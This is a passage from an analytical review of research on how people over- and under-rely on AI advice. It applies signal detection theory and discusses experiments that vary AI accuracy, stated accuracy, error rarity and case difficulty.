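Most people have some idea of which cases they find hard, so the change should be more gradual. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models this situation. A worker's chance of being right varies from case to case, and when the worker and the AI disagree, the worker follows the AI if that chance is below a cutoff. Expected accuracy rises with the cutoff until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, then falls. So the more accurate the AI is, the higher the cutoff should be and the more often the worker should follow the AI.

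Suppose a worker's chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across cases, so that h is 75%. Suppose also that the worker knows this chance in each case and uses the best cutoff, and that AI errors occur at random.

| AI accuracy (a) | Cases in which the worker should defer | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 36% | 16% | 76% |
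| 0.8 | 60% | 64% | 4% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 0.3% | 95.3% |

This worker makes the best possible decision every time and always ends up more accurate than the worker or the AI would be alone, yet the overreliance rate rises from 36% to 90%. Real people do not calculate like this, but a rise in their overreliance rate is also plausible. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, 2022) describes mostly rational behaviour in a game where the accuracy of the system's advice varied.

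The rates depend on what the person believes about the AI's accuracy as well as on the accuracy itself. If errors are independent, an AI with the hotel classifier's general accuracy of 86% would be right in 83% of its disagreements with the hotel participants. On the hand-picked reviews, the classifier was right in only 44.5% of disagreements. Participants who guessed its general accuracy correctly would have had good reason to switch to its answer often, and the experiment would have counted much of that switching as overreliance.

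### Discrimination and response bias

People can decide when to follow the AI by setting a cutoff on their own confidence, but they may also notice something wrong in the advice. Signal detection theory (Green and Swets, 1966) can describe such decisions. It separates how well someone tells two kinds of things apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to spotting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to model how people take advice. In their model, people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. When the AI disagrees, they form an impression of how credible its advice is and accept the advice if it seems credible enough.

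Right advice tends to seem more credible than wrong advice, but the two overlap. Some wrong advice looks convincing, and some right advice looks doubtful. The model treats both sets of impressions as bell curves of the same width. Two quantities then describe the person:

- Discrimination (d′, read "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. At d′ = 1 the average piece of right advice seems as credible as wrong advice one standard deviation above its average.
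- Response bias (c) is the position of the person's threshold for accepting advice, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the person accepts advice readily, and a positive c means that they tend to reject it.

Researchers can calculate both from two observed rates. The hit rate is the share of disagreements with right advice in which the person accepts the advice. The false alarm rate is the same share for wrong advice. On a two-option task, these are RAIR and 1 − RSR. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

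**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

For the hotel group without highlighting, rates of 29.59% and 28.13% give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56. For the bird group without explanations, 41.1% and 11.2% give a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.7. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they show that the groups had similar biases (c) and very different discrimination (d′).

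Like RAIR and RSR, d′ does not distinguish the ability to find faults in the advice from awareness of one's own uncertainty. Discrimination also depends on the material. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring an AI successfully, and the cues are much clearer in the maze task than in re-arrest predictions.

Berger and colleagues combine the two rates with h and a to calculate final accuracy:

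**Final accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − h)a·(hit rate)**

The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI are both right. The second covers wrong advice that the person correctly rejects, and the third covers right advice that corrects the person's error. As the AI's accuracy a rises, the second term shrinks and the third grows, so accepting right advice becomes more important than rejecting wrong advice. Berger and colleagues find that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that a bias toward accepting advice is better when the AI is more accurate. In the data they analyse, people accept less advice than is optimal under this model.

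### The best threshold with d′ = 1

Consider a person with d′ = 1 who wants as few wrong final answers as possible. They should accept advice whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, given how credible it seems. If the AI is usually right in disagreements, even fairly doubtful advice meets this condition. On a scale where the curve for wrong advice is centred on 0 and the curve for right advice on d′, the best threshold is:

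**threshold = d′/2 − ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′**

Here p is again the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement, and ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 50% the threshold is 0.5, halfway between the curves. At p = 80% it falls to −0.89, which is below the centre of the wrong-advice curve, so the person accepts 81% of wrong advice. At p = 90% it falls to −1.70.

| AI right in disagreements (p) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong acceptances per 100 disagreements | Wrong rejections per 100 disagreements | All errors per 100 disagreements |
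|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 31% | 15.4 | 15.4 | 30.9 |
| 80% | 97% | 81% | 16.2 | 2.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 96% | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The person has the same discrimination and uses the best possible threshold in every row, but accepts 31% of wrong advice in the first row and 96% in the last. Because wrong advice becomes rarer, wrong acceptances per 100 disagreements rise only slightly, from about 15 to about 16, and then fall to 10. Total errors fall by two thirds from the first row to the last.

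For someone with h = 0.7, the three rows correspond to an AI that is right in 70%, about 90% and about 95% of all cases. The overall overreliance rates, which also include cases where the person was wrong from the start, are 52%, 87% and 97%. In all three rows, this person follows the AI more often than it is right, so the behaviour would count as excessive under the first criterion in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. It would not under the other two, because the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice in every row.

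Lowering the rate of wrong acceptances would make the person worse off. If they kept the threshold of 0.5 when p is 90%, they would still accept only 31% of wrong advice, or about 3 wrong acceptances per 100 disagreements. But they would also reject 31% of right advice, adding about 28 errors. An intervention with this effect would cut the rate of accepting wrong advice by two thirds but triple the total number of errors.

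A high rate of accepting wrong advice is therefore not enough to show that people judged badly. If the AI is right in half of disagreements, a person with d′ = 1 who accepts 96% of wrong advice makes about 48 errors per 100 disagreements, when the best threshold would give 31. If the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, the same acceptance rate minimizes that person's errors. To show that the person judged badly, researchers would need evidence that another threshold would have served them better, or that they missed cues they could have used. Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure similarly compares performance with the best achievable.

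The last row also shows that judgement contributes little when the AI is very accurate. Accepting all advice would produce 10 errors per 100 disagreements, and the person with d′ = 1 makes 9.9. This person is a weak safeguard, even though their policy is the right one. An organisation that wants human reviewers to catch the remaining errors would have to improve their discrimination, for example by giving them better evidence.

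### When one kind of error costs more

The calculation counts all errors equally, but a rare error may do serious harm. Signal detection theory can take this into account. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to find the threshold that maximises expected payoff rather than the number of right answers.

On a two-option task, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice both lead to a wrong final answer. One mistake is worse than the other only if the two wrong answers differ in harm, or if it matters whether the AI caused the error. Suppose a doctor checks scans for tumours, and missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor has d′ = 1, and the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, whichever answer it gives.

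When the AI's advice is "no tumour", accepting it wrongly means missing a tumour. Missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly cancels the AI's nine-to-one odds of being right, so the best threshold returns to 0.5. The doctor should then accept only 31% of wrong advice, although this also means rejecting 31% of right advice. When the advice is "tumour", accepting it wrongly causes only a false alarm, and the doctor should accept almost all of it. An overreliance rate that pools the two kinds of advice hides this difference, so a doctor with a high pooled rate may be catching most of the AI's missed tumours or very few.

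If missing a tumour were 100 times as bad, the doctor would have to reject about 97% of correct "no tumour" advice to avoid accepting wrong advice. The AI would then have almost no influence on these decisions. Severe consequences can therefore justify a low rate of accepting wrong advice, but a person who is poor at telling right advice from wrong can achieve that rate only by ignoring most of the good advice too.

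Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores when errors differ in importance. These combine precision, the share of followed advice that is right, with recall, the share of right advice that the person follows. The F0.5-score gives precision more weight and so penalises following wrong advice more heavily. But F-scores also depend on the AI's accuracy. The F1-score, for example, weights precision and recall equally. For someone who follows all advice, it is 82% when the AI is right in 70% of cases and 95% when the AI is right in 90%.

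Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report an experiment in which the kinds of errors changed but accuracy did not clearly change. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others had various forms of help from an AI that was 70% accurate. The signal in this study is the theme itself, not the correctness of the advice, so c describes how much evidence people needed before reporting a theme.

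Accuracy and discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who received recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those without AI. They were therefore readier to report a theme, whether or not it was there. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and compare it to an investigator who accuses someone on weaker evidence. The participants without AI were very reluctant to report themes (their threshold, c, was about 1.16), so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how often themes are present and how serious each kind of error is.

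Experimenters also set these costs through how they pay participants. The hotel experiment paid the same for every right decision, so accepting wrong advice cost participants as much as rejecting right advice. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible had no reason to be especially careful about accepting wrong advice, even if that mistake would be far more serious in a hospital or a court.

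## Experiments that vary how often the AI is wrong

The signal detection model predicts that people who respond sensibly to a more accurate AI will accept a larger share of its wrong advice. To test this, researchers have to give some participants a more accurate AI than others, or make them believe they have one, and separately measure how often participants accept right and wrong advice. Some experiments don't separate the two, so they show that people follow a more accurate AI more often, but not whether they accept a larger share of its errors.

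### Giving participants a better or worse AI

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and another 84 after seeing the decision of a simulated facial recognition system. One group's system was right on 92.9% of pairs (6 errors) and another's on 54.8% (38 errors). They ran this comparison in two experiments and told participants the system's exact accuracy in only one.

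Participants relied more on the better system even without being told how accurate it was, according to a summary by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. The model predicts an effect in this direction. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that people can estimate an AI's accuracy without feedback by checking its advice on cases where they feel sure of the answer. If errors fall evenly across cases, someone who is sure about 20 pairs will see the worse system contradict them on about nine and the better system on one or two.

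*Knowing When to Pass* (Elder, Canfield and colleagues, 2022) found a more mixed result. Participants decided whether to bet on their team or pass in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group had a high-reliability AI, another had a low-reliability AI, and a third had no AI. Participants with the more reliable AI made more accurate decisions. They also followed its advice more often when it recommended passing, but not when it recommended betting.

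The payoffs rewarded risk-taking, and Elder and colleagues conclude that the AI was mainly useful for showing people when not to bet. The prediction therefore held for only one kind of advice. Even that evidence is indirect, because the measure pools right and wrong recommendations, so agreement can rise with the AI's accuracy even if people's behaviour doesn't change.

Participants in two experiments estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of either high or low accuracy (*It seems smart but it acts stupid*; Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*). In both experiments, participants trusted the accurate AI more, and Kahr and colleagues (2024) found that participants also relied on it more. Trust in the accurate AI grew over the 20 cases, and reliance on it did not decline.

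These findings support the idea that people follow a better AI more, but they do not provide an overreliance rate. A criminal sentence is a number, and a person can move their estimate part of the way towards the AI's, so there is no natural way to count how often they adopted the AI's wrong answer.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Green and colleagues on loan and pretrial decisions. Participants judged their own accuracy poorly and did not adapt their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

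### Changing only the stated accuracy

A group with a better AI also sees fewer errors, and often different ones. Researchers can avoid both differences by keeping the AI's answers the same and changing only the accuracy figure they give participants.

In a 2019 study summarised by He and colleagues, Yin and colleagues varied the accuracy they stated for an AI. Participants predicted whether people who had been on a date would want to meet again. When no accuracy was stated, participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it, and about 75% of their final answers matched the AI's. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. Stating 90% or 95% raised the share of matching answers to 80%.

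If initial disagreements were equally common in all groups, this increase corresponds to a switch rate of about 44%. For a person with h = 0.6 on a two-option task, increasing s from 30% to 44% raises the overreliance rate from 58% to 66% and lowers the underreliance rate from 28% to 22%. The stated figure no longer had an effect once participants learned midway how accurate the AI had been on the cases they had seen.

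He and colleagues tested a single stated accuracy, 75%, in a loan-prediction task where 281 participants could revise their first answers. They compared people who saw this figure with people who did not, and used analogies to explain it to some participants. Neither the figure nor the analogies led to appropriate reliance, and a second experiment with 248 participants also found no benefit from analogies. Participants relied on the AI too little, possibly because they overestimated their own skill.

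Such overconfidence would matter because a person who believes they get 75% of loans right, and who cannot judge individual cases, has no reason to defer to an AI with a stated accuracy of 75%. He and colleagues did not compare different accuracy levels, so their result does not contradict the prediction. Their result and those of Yin and colleagues together suggest that moderate accuracy figures have little effect.

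Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of stated accuracy in a face-matching task with 94 participants. Each participant judged four blocks of 48 pairs of faces, one without AI and three with AI predictions. Participants believed that each of the three blocks used a different system, and the screen showed the system's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. But all the predictions came from the same system, which was right on about 93% of pairs. The researchers rotated the blocks between participants, so every set of pairs appeared under every label.

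For this two-option task, the coefficients of the researchers' regression imply the following rates for a typical participant and a typical pair of faces.

| Stated accuracy | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27% | 5% |
| 70% | 21% | 6% |
| Unknown | 20% | 5% |

The averages over all participants and pairs would be somewhat higher, because hard pairs and weak participants push them up. The pattern fits the prediction, since participants accepted more wrong advice when they believed the system was better. But the evidence for a rise in overreliance is weak, because each block contained only three or four wrong predictions and two tests gave different results. In the regression, the harm done by wrong advice differed between the 95% and 70% labels (p = 0.019), while a direct comparison of these labels on wrong advice alone showed no significant difference (p =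 0.191).

### Why people might accept more errors from a better AI

The overreliance rate may be higher with a more accurate AI for at least three reasons. People may follow the AI because they believe it is accurate. They may miss its errors because errors are rare. Or the more accurate AI may err on cases that people find harder to judge.

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* did not vary the AI's accuracy, but it provides direct evidence that beliefs about an AI can change reliance. The researchers changed only how they presented the AI, either neutrally or as socially intelligent. The AI always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so it was right whenever the participant's first answer was wrong, which happened in 995 of 2,772 decisions (36%).

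With the socially intelligent presentation, participants abandoned more of their right answers (32.3%, up from 24.2%) and corrected more of their wrong ones (39.4%, up from 26.3%). In signal detection terms, c fell from about 0.67 to 0.36, while d′ remained low, at 0.07 and 0.19. The presentation mainly made participants more willing to accept advice. They could barely tell when the advice was right, and it was usually wrong, so they would have done better to ignore it.

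Studies that measure trust similarly find that people who trust the AI more tend to rely on it more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) finds a strong correlation between people's trust at the start of an interaction and their decisions to rely on the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variance in these measures, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the relationship appears fairly weak. These correlations also don't show whether trust made people follow the AI.

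**Rare errors.** People searching for targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. The same could happen when people look for an AI's mistakes. After a long run of good advice, they might check the next recommendation less carefully.

Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants completed a round where all of the AI's predictions were right and got feedback on their performance. When the AI later made wrong predictions, participants followed it more and made more errors. The experiment cannot show whether they stopped checking the predictions or reasonably inferred from the earlier round and the feedback that the AI was accurate.

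Studies of face matching without AI have found mixed effects of making mismatches rare. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies in which people were about equally accurate whether mismatched faces were rare or common. In a third study, by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed more mismatches when these were rare. Participants received feedback on their decisions in that study but not in the other two. Several studies also found that people became more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. This is a change in response bias, which can happen without people looking any less carefully.

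Kokje and colleagues studied how people with AI help judge pairs when mismatches are rare. Their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Participants did not know these percentages or the AI's accuracy. The frequency of mismatches had no significant effect on overall accuracy, although participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

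The regression implies that a typical participant correctly judged about 87% of mismatches in the first block, 64% in the second and 87% in the third. There is no obvious reason why mismatches should be hard to detect at 10% and easy at 5%. The difficulty of individual pairs probably had a large influence on these results, because the second block had only four mismatches and the third only two, and the researchers could not rotate the pairs between blocks.

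The AI was wrong three times in every block, so the experiment also tested rare mismatches rather than rare AI errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) used 10% mismatches and told participants how common they were. According to Kokje and colleagues, those participants also leaned towards "match". The system in that experiment made no errors, so the experiment can't show how often people catch them.

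If an AI improves by solving the cases that people also find easy, the overreliance rate can rise even though people's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose an AI errs on 40 of 100 cases. People working alone answer 30 of these correctly 90% of the time and the other ten 40% of the time. An improved AI errs only on those ten harder cases. A person who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements with either AI would have an overreliance rate of 46% with the old one and 72% with the new one. If the improved AI instead erred only on ten of the easier cases, the rate would fall to 37%.

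This may have affected the comparison by Carragher and Hancock. They chose the simulated system's errors using similarity ratings from a real facial recognition system, because such a system errs on the pairs of different people it rates most similar and the pairs of photographs of the same person it rates least similar. A system with six errors therefore fails only on the most extreme pairs, while one with 38 also fails on many less extreme ones. If the extreme pairs are hard for people too, the overreliance rate would be higher with the more accurate system even if participants treated both systems identically. Participants also saw a different number of errors from each system and held different beliefs about the two systems, so the experiment cannot separate the three explanations.

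### Equal accuracy, different errors

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, published in November 2025, kept the AI's accuracy the same and varied the errors it made. In its two-step experiment, 46 people read the symptoms of fictitious patients and decided whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue.

Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two models. One model was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease. The other was trained on data with class imbalance, which means that some outcomes were much more common than others. About 90% of its training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. On the same test set, the first model was right in 81.9% of cases and the second in 73.2%. But the researchers chose 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so a was 50% in both conditions. Participants did not know about the imbalance.

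| Measure | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| Right first answers abandoned after wrong advice | 42% | 25% |

Both differences between the models were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for RAIR and p = 0.011 for RSR). RAIR fell by 43 percentage points, although both models were wrong equally often. If the models' accuracy had also differed, researchers could easily have attributed this drop to accuracy.

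Participants rejected most of the unbalanced model's advice, which the paper suggests was because they noticed its systematic errors. But they do not seem to have learned which advice was wrong. They accepted right advice in only 12% of the cases where they had been wrong, yet gave up 25% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. People who could recognise the model's errors would accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

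The instructions may also explain the low RAIR. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases, but the dataset had as many dengue patients as cold patients. A participant who took the instructions seriously would have had good reason to reject most dengue diagnoses, and each correct diagnosis they rejected would have lowered their RAIR. This does not explain why participants gave in to wrong advice more often than to right advice.

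The experiment also examined base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Before seeing the advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, which the paper takes as a sign that they largely accounted for its rarity. This standard is lenient, since their odds of choosing dengue rather than a cold were still about 0.63. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, although the instructions described colds as more common.

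The balanced model's advice reduced the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while the unbalanced model's advice raised them by about 58%. With the unbalanced model, dengue also became more common among participants' first answers as the trials went on. The paper concludes that the AI's bias and the human bias reinforced each other.

This drift is a problem for RAIR and RSR, in which the first answer counts as the person's own judgement. If the AI's advice on earlier patients affects people's first answers on later ones, their unaided accuracy changes during the experiment, and so does the set of cases included in each measure. A separate group that never sees the AI would show how much first answers change without it.

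The findings are strong evidence that reliance can change a great deal while AI accuracy stays the same. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the AI's errors alone, because the models also differed in which cases they got right. A participant's RAIR depends only on those cases.

### A design that can separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving every group the same wrong recommendations and comparing overreliance only on those. Suppose each participant judges 100 cases, and the AI gives the same wrong answers on ten test cases in every group. In half of the groups, the AI is right on the other 90 cases, so a is 90%. In the other half, it is also wrong on 30 of those 90, so a is 60%. The researchers then vary the accuracy they tell participants the AI has.

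| AI errors seen | Stated accuracy 90% | Stated accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | Group A | Group B |
| 40 of 100 | Group C | Group D |

Groups A and B see the same advice, so if group A accepts more of the ten wrong answers, the difference comes from what participants believe about the AI. If group A also accepts more of them than group C, then how often the AI errs matters even when participants have read the same accuracy figure. The test cases should come late in the experiment, after participants have had time to notice how often the AI errs.

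The researchers can also use groups C and D to test whether the overreliance rate depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. They can mix the ten test cases with the other 30 errors in the same part of the experiment, then compare each participant's overreliance rate on the two sets. Each participant judges both sets under the same conditions, so a consistent difference must come from the cases. If the rate is higher on the ten test cases, an AI that improved until it erred only on them would raise the overreliance rate even if participants behaved no differently.

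The comparison between A and C is harder to interpret than the others because people who see many errors may stop believing the stated accuracy, as the results of Yin and colleagues suggest. Withholding feedback would reduce this problem, and asking participants to estimate the AI's accuracy at the end would show how much of it remained. If groups A and C gave similar estimates but A still caught fewer of the ten errors, the more likely explanation would be that people miss errors more often when errors are rare.

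The design also requires deception, because groups B and C receive a false accuracy figure. Kokje and colleagues already used false figures in an experiment that resembles the comparison between A and B. Their experiment could also test the effect of error frequency if it added groups that see the same test errors among many more wrong recommendations.

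## Experiments that vary how hard the wrongly answered cases are

To test directly how the difficulty of the cases an AI gets wrong affects reliance, researchers can keep its accuracy the same and have it err on easier or harder cases. Some have counted how often people accept the wrong answers. Others have asked what people conclude about an AI after it fails on something easy or hard, which could affect how they treat its later advice.

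### Effort and doubt

A case can be hard because it takes a lot of work. Most people can solve a large maze if they are patient enough, and the answer is then certain. A case can also be hard because several answers seem plausible, however long someone thinks about it. A short biography takes seconds to read but may leave open whether the person is a psychologist or a professor. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, call this second kind of difficulty "decision difficulty". They consider it closer to the difficulty of many real tasks, such as assessing medical images, where equally complex images can differ in how clear the diagnosis is.

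Researchers can vary effort by changing the case itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues generated mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Six online workers tried the mazes without AI. The researchers kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a larger one only if at least one failed.

To measure doubt, researchers need answers from people working without AI. Zhang and colleagues used the share of people who chose the most popular answer, called m here. Their task had five possible answers, so m could not be lower than 20%, and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

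**Decision difficulty = 1 − (m − 0.2)/0.8**

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five options. The researchers had first asked participants to rate each case's difficulty, but the ratings drifted as participants saw more cases, and the question distracted them from the task.

This score does not depend on whether the popular answer is right. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) instead defines the difficulty of a maths question as the share of people who get it wrong. Their preregistration, *Human learning about AI performance*, defines easy questions as the lowest tenth on this measure and hard questions as the highest tenth.

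A case can be easy by one definition and hard by the other. Suppose 80% of people mistake a surgeon for a physician and the other 20% answer correctly. The disagreement score is 0.25, which is fairly easy, but the share of wrong answers is 80%, which is very hard. If the AI also says "physician", the overreliance rate on this case will be about 80% even if nobody pays attention to the AI. To interpret an overreliance rate, readers need to know how many people choose the AI's particular wrong answer unaided, and neither measure of difficulty gives that number.

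Doubt also has more than one cause. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an adviser's limited knowledge from uncertainty caused by variability in the outcomes. The same distinction applies to the person who receives the advice. Someone unfamiliar with universities may confuse a teacher with a professor, while a better-informed person could correct the AI's mistake. But expertise will not help much if the text doesn't contain the answer.

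### Short biographies that leave room for doubt

Zhang and colleagues asked 200 participants to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. The AI was a simple text classifier that got 89% of biographies right in testing. Its prediction appeared above the text from the start, so this was a one-step design. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for or against the prediction, while the other 103 saw no highlights.

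The researchers started with 30 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Twelve volunteers labelled them without AI, and the researchers dropped 11 for which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's, because people who agreed with the AI on those might only have shared its opinion. From the remaining 19, they chose 14 with a wide range of difficulty. In the easiest, the AI classified an elementary school teacher as a professor. In the hardest, it classified a teacher as a psychologist. Her biography said that her centre helps children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement.

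Each participant first judged nine of these 14 biographies alone. They then judged the other five with AI, mixed with another 14 that the AI got right, so the AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies (73.7%). Participants did not know this figure and received no feedback. The researchers split the biographies at random for each participant, so some people judged a given biography alone and others judged it with AI. The answers without AI provided the final difficulty scores and a baseline, which most studies of overreliance lack.

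Participants were much more likely to agree with the wrong AI when the task was harder. In the researchers' regression, each increase of 0.1 in the difficulty score multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9. They also grouped the biographies into easy (a score below 0.25), medium, and hard (above 0.5). Their coefficients for these groups imply that a typical participant would choose the AI's wrong answer at the following rates.

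| Biographies | Without AI | With AI, no explanation | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The overreliance rate in the third column rises from 21% to 74% as the biographies get harder. Among people without AI, the rate of the same wrong answers rose from 4% to 51%. About nine tenths of the rise in the overreliance rate would therefore have occurred without any advice, so it is not strong evidence that people rely more on an AI when they are in doubt.

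The 12 volunteers evidently missed at least one biography on which people already agreed with the AI. Participants without AI gave the AI's wrong answer to the hard biographies so often that it must have been the most popular answer to at least one of the three. They were right on only about 34% of hard biographies. If their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong professions, they would have matched the AI's answer about 17% of the time, a third as often as they did.

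### How much the advice added

Without explanations, the AI's influence was larger on the harder biographies, where people were in doubt, when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured in odds. The advice raised agreement by 17 percentage points on easy biographies and by 22 on medium and hard ones, but it multiplied the odds of agreement by 6.4 on easy biographies and by only 2.6 on the others.

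The switch rate (s) gives a third result, rising from about 18% on easy biographies to 29% on medium ones and 46% on hard ones. These figures assume that everyone who would have chosen the AI's answer without advice still chooses it with advice. On easy biographies, 96% of people would have chosen something else without advice, and the advice raised the share choosing the AI's answer by 17 percentage points. Dividing 17 by 96 gives the switch rate of about 18%.

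The switch rate is the most relevant of these scales for judging a person's disposition to rely on AI, because it leaves out people who would have made the AI's mistake on their own. By this measure, difficulty raises the overreliance rate both because more people make that mistake by themselves and because more of the others give up their own answer. These switch rates are estimates, since nobody recorded a first answer on the cases that participants judged with AI.

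Most of the earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues summarise also found that people relied more on AI when a task seemed harder to them. Chiang and Yin found that people relied more on an AI for unfamiliar kinds of cases, where they expected to do worse themselves. Parkes found that reliance rose with how difficult a task felt, not with its objective complexity. But Cao and Huang found that people looked at the AI's recommendation for longer on difficult tasks without agreeing with it more often.

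People working without the AI got 93% of the easy biographies right, but showing them a wrong prediction lowered this to 78%. Zhang and colleagues had expected the AI to have little influence on easy decisions. Such errors are hard to explain as sensible deference to a better-informed adviser. Some participants may have read quickly and accepted the label above the text, especially since a correct answer earned only one penny. Ninety-one participants answered an optional survey afterwards, and their answers showed no clear link between difficulty and how much they said they had considered the AI.

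### When the explanations helped

The paper's main conclusion is that explanations reduce overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This is based on a regression over all 14 biographies, in which the effect of explanations changed with difficulty (p = 0.039). At a difficulty of zero, the odds of agreeing with the AI when it was wrong were about three times as high for people without explanations as for people with them. The gap closes at a difficulty of about 0.5, and above that the estimates suggest that people with explanations agreed slightly more.

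The evidence is weaker within each difficulty level. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the increase in agreement over the baseline without AI differed between people with and without explanations. They found no significant difference for easy (p = 0.141), medium (p = 0.21) or hard biographies (p = 0.585). Both increases are measured from the same baseline, so these tests also compare the two groups' agreement directly. The results therefore do not confirm that explanations helped on the three easy biographies, although the drop from 21% to 13% is consistent with that.

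Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to check the AI only if they already have a fairly clear idea of the answer. For example, a classifier might mislabel a schoolteacher's biography as a psychologist's. A reader who knows the person is a teacher can see from the highlighted words why the classifier got it wrong, but one who can't decide between the two jobs may find those words plausible evidence for the AI's answer.

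### Large mazes that take effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite pattern for explanations. In their first maze study, 340 participants had to choose the true exit from four possible ones. The AI suggested an exit, and half of the participants also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall. Participants with small and medium mazes had six error trials among 30 mazes, while those with large mazes had three among 15.

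Without highlighting, participants overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in large ones. The researchers attribute both results to the effort of checking the AI's answer. Larger mazes take more effort to check by hand, which makes accepting the answer more attractive. Following a highlighted path takes little effort even in a large maze, so highlighting saves the most work there.

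Part of the rise from small to medium mazes may be unrelated to this choice. All six pre-test workers solved every small maze, so participants would rarely have chosen the AI's wrong exit unaided. At least one worker failed on each of the larger mazes, and a participant guessing at random among four exits would pick the AI's wrong one 25% of the time. Unlike the biography experiment, the comparison between maze sizes has no baseline without AI, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to such errors. The effect of highlighting is more reliable evidence because it compares people who worked on mazes of the same size.

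Follow-up experiments support the idea that the effort of checking matters. When the AI described its path in words (such as "left, up, right"), overreliance was higher than when it highlighted the path, and no lower than when it gave no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, the overreliance rate fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, 114 participants overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The larger payment would have helped little if people could not tell whether the AI was wrong.

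The two sets of results are compatible because the explanations do different things. A highlighted path lets someone verify the AI's answer, and saves more work in larger mazes. Highlighted words in a biography show what influenced the classifier but don't establish which profession is right. A claim that explanations help on hard tasks should therefore specify the kind of difficulty and what the explanation lets people check.

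The experiments also differ in their tasks and numbers of options, so this account remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by varying effort and doubt within one task. For example, they could use long biographies that contain one decisive sentence and short biographies that are ambiguous. If the account is right, an explanation that points to the decisive sentence should help with the long biographies but do little for the ambiguous ones.

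### What people infer from easy and hard errors

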